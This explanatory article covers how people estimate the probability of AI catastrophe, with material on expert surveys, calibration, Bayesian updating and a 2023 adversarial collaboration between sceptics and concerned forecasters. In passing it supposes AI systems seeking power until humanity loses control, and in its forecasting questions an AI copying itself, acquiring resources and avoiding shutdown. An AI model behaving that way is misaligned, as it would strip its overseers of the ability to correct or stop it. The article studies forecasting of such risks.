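# How prior beliefs, temperament and analogies shape judgements of AI risk

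## What a probability of AI catastrophe means and when it is well calibrated

P(doom) is an informal name for the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence (AI) causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Estimates cover nearly the whole scale. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

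When two people give different probabilities of AI catastrophe, some of the gap may come from evidence that only one of them has, and some from what each brought to the evidence. Everyone starts from a prior, the probability a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. People also differ in disposition (a stable tendency, such as proneness to anxiety or readiness to trust) and in their mood on the day. And since nobody has yet met a machine more capable than humanity, people reason from something more familiar, such as a software bug or a new species, and may take a probability from the comparison. It is hard to say how much each of these matters without knowing what each person's number refers to, because two people who both say "10%" may have different events in mind.

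### Which event, by when, on what condition

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, uses one of the broadest definitions. It asks survey respondents how likely progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no deadline. This definition includes a future in which everyone lives but people have permanently lost control of their affairs. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) includes the full question.

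The Forecasting Research Institute collects and studies probability forecasts of narrower events. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts exchanged arguments with superforecasters, generalists with top records in earlier tournaments on short-run world events. Rose Hadshar, in a write-up with the institute, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and says extinction includes any fall of the population below 5,000. Forecasters gave separate probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

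In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about the 10% threshold, conditional on how fast AI progresses. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panel members made one forecast for slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and another for rapid progress by 2030, where AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

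Largely the same people answered each version of the question in the tournament, so comparing their answers shows how much these choices matter. The AI experts' median for 2100 was 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. Changing only the deadline from 2030 to 2100 raised the superforecasters' median for extinction from 0.0001% to 0.38%, a factor of 3,800. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 also rose, from 0.225% to 1%, when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, here roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour across the board) arrives by 2070.

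People who agree about AI risk can quote different probabilities of catastrophe if only some of them assume that AGI arrives. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, that catastrophe has a 20% chance if it does, and that weaker AI adds almost no risk. Their P(doom) is about 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. A colleague who agrees on every point but quotes only the conditional figure, 20%, will sound twice as pessimistic.

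Human extinction requires much more than the collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that because people live scattered across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. A 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, which a bad pandemic or a financial crisis would meet. The trade publication IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The study's 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030.

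News reports often omit the differences between estimates. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives two figures of 10% within a few lines of each other. One is the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans, potentially within a decade. The other is the MIT panel's estimate for harm of at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

### The current spread

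The newest large survey of AI researchers is AI Impacts' fourth, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance of catastrophe. 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The answers were over 18 months old when published, and only about 10% of the invited researchers replied. AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because they publish less than they used to at the venues it draws on.

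| Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, 2023 (history) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | Kauk |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
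| AI experts, 2022 (history) | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | 12% | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (history) | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | 2.13% | Hadshar |
| AI experts, 2022 (history) | Extinction, or under 5,000 survivors | 2100 | 3% | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (history) | Extinction, or under 5,000 survivors | 2100 | 0.38% | Hadshar |

Medians hide most of the disagreement. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 70%. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A median can jump like that if many people answer in round numbers. The table also doesn't show that experts became less worried between 2022 and 2026, because the two panels had different members and the later one gave conditional estimates.

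Superforecasters gave the lowest probabilities of extinction in 2022, but in 2026 they gave the highest probability of a much smaller AI disaster. LEAP members estimated the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. These superforecasters seem to think that AI will probably do serious harm, but doubt that the harm would grow to the scale of extinction.

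Safety researchers who speak publicly tend to give higher probabilities over shorter periods. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Others avoid giving a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His estimate is about loss of control, not extinction, and nobody can confidently convert it into a percentage. Hinton does give a number, but he told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.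 People who volunteer a figure to the press are also a poor sample of their field.

The sharpest contrast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, whose organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed. A "concerned" group of domain experts put the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a "skeptical" group made up mainly of superforecasters put it at 0.12%.

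There is plenty of polling on the public's views of AI catastrophe, but little of it yields a probability. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), from the blog SmarterArticles, cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. That figure is the share of respondents who chose one of two phrases, not the public's P(doom), and a person might call a 15% chance "somewhat likely".

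### Probability, worry, attitude and policy

A probability is an estimate of how likely an event is. Worry is a feeling about that event, a general attitude is a judgement of whether AI is good or bad, and a policy preference is a view on what to do. People often infer one of these from another, but the survey results are good reasons not to.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 68.3% of researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. These answers are consistent, because someone can expect AI to go well and still think it has a one in twenty chance of killing everyone.

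People's policy views also don't follow directly from their probabilities. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, half of the researchers gave at least 10% to the worst outcomes, but only 34% favoured slower global progress over the next five years, and another 34% wanted it faster. Conversely, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below half a percent, yet when Hadshar and the institute looked at how they would split an extra $10,000 among existential risks, AI got the largest share. A person can consistently consider a risk low and still make it a high priority if they think it has too little funding now.

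Among the American public, support for caution may have little to do with extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and the summary mentions jobs as a concern. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers. About 64% found it somewhat or very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be good, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. The sample is too small to show much about researchers in general, but plausibility, expected effect and policy preference are different things, and the poll measured them separately.

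Agreement scales can be even harder to interpret. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible, but we can't infer a person's P(doom) from them. This matters for studies of temperament and AI risk because a trait could predict how worried people feel without predicting the probability they would give.

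The wording of a question can also affect the probabilities people give. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts for a framing that promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts used three versions of its question, and the mean across all three (18.2%) was almost the same as the mean for the general version, which partly answers the criticism. But all three versions concern the same extreme outcome, so the comparison cannot show what people would have said if nobody had raised extinction first.

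### Odds, calibration and the Brier score

Percentages make disagreements near zero look smaller than they are, and odds show their size more clearly. If p is a probability, the odds are p/(1 − p). In the 22-person study, the concerned group's 20% is therefore odds of 1 to 4, and the sceptical group's 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, which differ by a factor of about 208. Estimates of 20% and 40% are about as far apart in percentage points, but their odds differ by a factor of less than 3.

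A sceptic with a prior of 0.12% would need evidence about 208 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it is if none is coming to reach 20%. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio. On the scale of log-odds, which are the logarithm of the odds, each likelihood ratio becomes a distance, and the distances for independent pieces of evidence add up.

Forecasters look at calibration and discrimination to judge whose probabilities are better. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated person gives claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them come true. Discrimination is how well a person's forecasts separate the things that happen from the things that do not.

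The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines the two. It is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Take ten claims, of which five come true, and two invented forecasters. Ana is bold. Ben says 50% every time.

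| Forecast | Came true | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, 90% on five claims | 3 of 5 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| Ana, 10% on the other five | 2 of 5 | 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.01 = 1.65 |
| Ben, 50% on all ten | 5 of 10 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 |

Ana's score is 3.30/10 = 0.33 and Ben's is 0.25, so Ben wins. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which claims will come true. Ana's forecasts did contain some information, since 60% of the claims she favoured came true, against 40% of the others, but she was far too confident. If she had given 60% to the claims she favoured and 40% to the others, she would have scored 0.24 and narrowly beaten him.

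Ana's score of 0.33 splits into three parts. Giving every claim the base rate of 50% would score 0.25. Her calibration error adds (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, and her discrimination subtracts (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01. Her overconfidence therefore raised her score nine times as much as her discrimination lowered it.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and a P(doom) for 2100 is a single forecast whose outcome is more than seventy years away. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, the person who said 0.12% will get a better Brier score than the person who said 20%, but the second person also thought that outcome four times as likely as a catastrophe. If there is a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that extinction can happen despite a low estimate, just as survival can follow a high one.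 Even ten independent dangers, each with a true risk of 20%, would all pass harmlessly about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power).

Agreement among forecasters does not show that their probabilities are well calibrated. When Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 large language models, their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among humans. Kauk thinks it unlikely that the models reached this position independently, since their training data probably include the published polls. Human experts who read the same essays and talk to the same colleagues may also not form their estimates independently, though to a lesser degree.

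Researchers therefore use three substitutes. One is to score people on short-run questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year, and give more weight to those who do well. This produces real scores, but Hadshar found only limited evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are, so no one knows how well accuracy over one year predicts accuracy over a century.

Researchers can also check coherence, meaning whether a person's probabilities fit together. Extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100, and an AI catastrophe cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. The LEAP experts' medians for a world of rapid progress pass the second check, at 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. But checking coherence only reveals contradictions, so Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's near-zero could each belong to a coherent set of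 beliefs.

The last substitute is to look at how well engineers, biologists or geopolitical forecasters have judged their own subjects, and to assume that their skill carries over to AI. Superforecasters are the usual example, but their record is mostly on short-run geopolitical and economic questions. Hadshar cautions that there is limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects, long horizons, or events unlike earlier ones.

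## How starting assumptions survive shared evidence

Two people can read the same papers, agree on how strong the evidence in them is, and still come away with very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, explains how. In odds, the rule is:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

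The posterior odds are a person's odds once they have taken the evidence into account.

### The same evidence from two starting points

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person study, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% (odds of 0.25) and the sceptics' was 0.12% (odds of about 0.0012). If both groups agree that some new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe, each should triple its odds. The concerned group's odds rise to 0.75, a probability of 43%, and the sceptics' rise to 0.0036, a probability of 0.36%. The gap between the groups' probabilities therefore grows from about 20 percentage points to more than 42.

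The table shows what happens as more evidence of the same strength arrives, if each piece is independent of the others.

| Pieces of evidence | Concerned | Sceptical | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the groups' odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 208 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.36% | 42.5 | 208 |
| 3 | 87% | 3.1% | 84.0 | 208 |
| 5 | 98% | 23% | 75.8 | 208 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 98.6% | 1.4 | 208 |

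Each piece of evidence multiplies both groups' odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes. In natural log-odds, the groups start 5.3 apart and each piece adds 1.1 to both, so a sceptic needs five pieces to get to roughly where the concerned group began. With enough evidence the groups' percentages converge, but only after a long stretch in which they seem to disagree more than they did at the start.

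Reassuring evidence narrows the gap. If both groups see something three times as probable in a world without a catastrophe as in a world with one, their estimates drop to 7.7% and 0.04%, less than 8 percentage points apart. The two groups can therefore seem to be converging after good news, or polarising after bad news, when both have only updated correctly.

This calculation assumes that both groups give the evidence the same likelihood ratio, but they may not. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on the 22-person study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a "yes" as a system that defies a powerful government, while someone who doubts the danger may imagine an innocuous event that technically meets the question's criteria. Each person's prior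 then sets their starting odds and also affects what they take the evidence to be.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts Robert Aumann's result that rational Bayesians with the same priors must assign the same probabilities if those probabilities, and their rationality, are common knowledge among them. If two people know each other's estimates and still disagree, they had different priors, they don't fully trust each other's honesty or reasoning, or at least one of them isn't reasoning as a Bayesian would. The paper notes that the assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful in real disputes.

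### Where the starting number comes from

A person's prior on AI catastrophe depends a lot on which outcome they treat as the default. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. The default therefore affects whether a person wants an explanation of why things would go so badly wrong or of why humanity would be spared.

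One concerned participant, asked for the best arguments on each side, summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and the concerned case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". An outcome is conjunctive if it requires several things to happen. Its probability is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones, so every extra requirement that is less than certain makes the outcome less likely.

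The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI systems that are highly capable, plan ahead and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
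| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

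Carlsmith assigns each of his six premises a probability of at least 40%, but multiplying them gives about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he worked, asked a group of reviewers for their own probabilities. Although they all read the same six-step argument, their overall estimates ranged from far below 0.01% to more than 75%.

Modest differences on each premise can produce much of this spread. A reader who gives each of the six premises 90% reaches 53% for the conclusion, while a reader who gives each 50% reaches 1.6%. Their disagreement on any one premise would seem ordinary, with odds that differ by a factor of nine, but their odds for the conclusion differ by a factor of about 70.

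Critics think such chains push people towards probabilities that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The probability of each premise has to be conditional on the earlier ones being true, which makes it hard to judge. If AI systems have become that capable and people have deployed them despite the difficulty of aligning them, then the world is already going badly, and someone judging the fifth premise should take that into account. Many people will instead judge each premise from the standpoint of today. People are also reluctant to write down 97%, so a chain with more steps tends to give a lower answer even when the extra steps are almost certain. And a single chain covers only one route to catastrophe, so forecasters have to add the probability of every other route to the product.

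The same method can also produce a very high estimate of risk. Suppose humanity survives only if six things go right, such as solving alignment in time and getting rival developers to cooperate, and suppose each has an 80% chance given the others. The chance of survival is then 26%, and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Choosing which outcome to split into steps therefore pushes the answer in one direction.

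Sceptics reasonably respond that long arguments about the future have a bad record. A concerned participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, setting out the other side's case, wrote that "these types of arguments are often wrong" as a reference class, because they involve several steps without direct evidence and use vague concepts such as intelligence. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to give a mechanism, while anyone who predicts continuity can just cite the record, so the concerned side would need longer arguments even if it had no particular preference for them. Another reader agreed, but thought that a position which needs a long argument is still more likely to be wrong, whatever the reason for the length. That seems right as a starting point, but it can't settle how low the starting probability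 should be, since people disagree about which past arguments belong in the comparison.

A prior may also depend on how someone asks for it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public on the risk of extinction. When it asked for percentages, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute wrote in the discussion below its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

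The new version changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the drop. One reader in that discussion thought the format caused most of it, because people usually see percentages between 5 and 95 and see odds in contexts like lotteries. Another suspected the examples, and suggested a survey that pairs percentages with rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and odds with common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

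The employee expected a smaller effect on the people in the institute's tournament, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If switching to odds lowered experts' answers by a factor of only a thousand, an estimate of 3% would become 0.003%. The survey also suggests that people who have never thought about extinction may have no stable prior and may make up an answer on the spot, using whatever numbers are in front of them.

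### Four months of argument in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion could bring the views of people with different starting points closer together. Hadshar and the institute count 169 forecasters, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked in teams through a four-stage process between June and October 2022. The institute offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted others' forecasts accurately.

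The experts and superforecasters disagreed about more than AI. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which is hard to explain if the disagreement was only about how AI works.

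The institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

Some participants blamed the format. One wrote in the comments on the institute's announcement that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning, and that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated topics and wanted live calls. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a major concern (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters).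 The experts who stayed may therefore not have been typical of their fields.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a different objection. He argued that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. If he was right, a longer and better-supported exchange should have brought the groups closer together, and the institute set one up the following spring.

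### Eight weeks with the other side in 2023

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work on a joint project in which each side has to describe the other's view fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change its mind. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

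The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had written good rationales. Nine of them were superforecasters. The organisers also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

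In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is much stricter than the one AI Impacts uses in its surveys. It excludes a future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines.

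Participants could work 3 to 10 hours a week for hourly pay, and some worked extra hours unpaid. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had more to read, including a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

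| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points. The ratio of their odds fell from 333 to 208, so the gap in log-odds shrank by only about 8%.

Much of that small movement came from outside the debate. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and governments were starting to respond. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the policy response, and one of these went from 60% to 30%. Another said they better understood how often other species had gone extinct after humans arrived. One moved some probability from catastrophe to a non-catastrophic AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered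 them, and one only corrected a typo. The study had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without talking to the other side, so the effect of the conversations themselves is unknown.

In the last column, the highest sceptic and the lowest concerned participant ended up with nearly the same estimate, at 2% and 2.4%. The sceptics all thought the risk was small, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 20,000, far more than the factor of 208 between the two groups' medians.

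The result looks less odd next to other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Few gave up their original theory. Those scholars could also often run an experiment together, which is impossible for events in 2100.

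### The search for cruxes

The collaboration also aimed to find cruxes. In this study, a crux was a question whose answer, due by 2030, would change a participant's probability of catastrophe by 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Forecasters spent about ten minutes each on the 33 most promising, and about an hour each on four that the organisers developed further.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which is how much uncertainty a person should expect its answer to remove. On the logarithmic scale they used, this comes to:

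$$\text{VOI} = H(p) - \big[\,c\,H(p_1) + (1-c)\,H(p_0)\,\big]$$

$$H(x) = -x\log_{10}x - (1-x)\log_{10}(1-x)$$

Here $p$ is the person's current probability of catastrophe, $c$ is the probability they give to a "yes" on the crux, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are their probabilities of catastrophe after a "yes" and a "no". $H$ measures uncertainty, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

In one example, a forecaster called Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. Her uncertainty starts at 0.217, and she expects it to be 0.213 once she knows the answer, so the question removes about 2% of her uncertainty on average. The concerned group's highly ranked cruxes were about as informative.

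Some popular topics were not useful as cruxes. For the median person in both groups, it made no difference whether American economic growth averaged at least 4% up to 2030, whether the government required tests before AI systems were deployed, or whether AI became a partisan issue. Many participants thought 4% growth would not be very surprising by historical standards, or didn't see a clear link between growth and catastrophe.

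One of the best questions for narrowing the groups' disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

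But this average hides how far the sceptics would move on evidence they did not expect to see. The median sceptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance and said it would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 10. The median concerned participant gave the finding a 25% chance and would have stayed at about 25% on catastrophe. If METR did reach that conclusion, the groups' odds of catastrophe would differ by a factor of 33 instead of 333.

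### Why they stayed apart

Poor understanding of the other side probably explains little of the deadlock. At the end of the project, participants listed the best three arguments for each side, and each group's list for its opponents mostly matched the opponents' own. A reader of the institute's summary spotted one exception. The concerned group's list included the argument that survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics' list of concerned arguments left it out. So the sceptics could reproduce the arguments about alignment and rapid progress, but apparently not the assumption that disaster is the default, which gives those arguments much of their force. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper level of understanding than the ability to summarise a view, and that reaching it might take longer than eight weeks.

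The groups trusted different people. For the sceptics, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether the median superforecaster would come to put extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast at all in response to the alignment researchers. The median concerned participant would have changed theirs somewhat in response to the superforecasters, though much less than in response to the researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably expect those whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only when something important has come to light, which they consider a more likely explanation than simple loyalty. If so, distrust helps to explain why the disagreement lasts, though not where it came from, because each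 side discounts what would otherwise be strong evidence that intelligent people on the other side have looked at the same arguments and disagree.

A lack of evidence before 2030 must also be part of the answer, and for the sceptics this is partly a matter of arithmetic. A person's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will one day be above 1%, so it is coherent for a sceptic to expect to remain sceptical. However, participants considered each crux separately, and the study did not ask what they would think if several surprising things happened together. They also made these forecasts in the spring of 2023, so their expectations about 2030 reflect how people then imagined the successors of GPT-4.

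The two groups disagreed much less about AI over the very long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will cause at least one very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. Those odds differ by a factor of about 1.6.

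The two groups differ mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. A 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years includes only about 2.3 percentage points before 2100. But the thousand-year question also covers milder outcomes than the question about 2100, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from the broader event. When Rosenberg and colleagues kept the deadline at 2100 and asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the concerned group put the probability at 32% and the sceptics put it at 1%. This gap is large, but much smaller than the one for existential catastrophe.

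Different priors fit all of this fairly well. Someone who believes that the world changes slowly can accept that AI will be better than people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 and still expect it to take centuries to displace people. The tournament results also support this account, because participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for diseases and nuclear war. But the evidence is mostly that the other explanations seem too weak, along with participants' own descriptions of why they disagree. People are not always right about where their beliefs come from. The institute's staff also wondered whether personality plays a part, because they had noticed that the sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines.

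Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation for the 2022 deadlock. They argue that perfect Bayesians would have changed their forecasts after examining the evidence, but that ordinary people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they can't be proved wrong for decades. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. The overestimates suggest that these participants had a poor picture of opinion outside their own circle. The difference between their short-run and long-run forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who honestly believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for 2100.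 Motivated reasoning could just as easily keep a superforecaster's estimate at 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 short-run questions, so their short-run record gives little reason to think that only one group's reasoning was biased.

The collaboration does not measure how experts in general respond to argument. With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's forecast, and a couple of different recruits could have changed it severalfold. Small changes in procedure also mattered. The organisers asked participants nearly the same METR question twice, and the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe after a "yes" was 0.25% when they had ten minutes and 1% when they had an hour. Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that, with so few participants, they cannot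 reliably rank many of the cruxes. More importantly, the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly. The groups' median odds of extinction from AI differed by a factor of 333, compared with about 8 between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. This selection left out people with intermediate views, who might have been easier to persuade.

### Who does change their mind

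A survey at a public lecture gives some idea of how less committed people respond. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded.

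The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most people (61%) stayed in the same range. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine went up and none went down. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven went up and one went down. Of the 10 self-described experts, none went up and two went down. These groups started with similar estimates, so earlier exposure to the subject seems to have affected how far people moved more than where they began.

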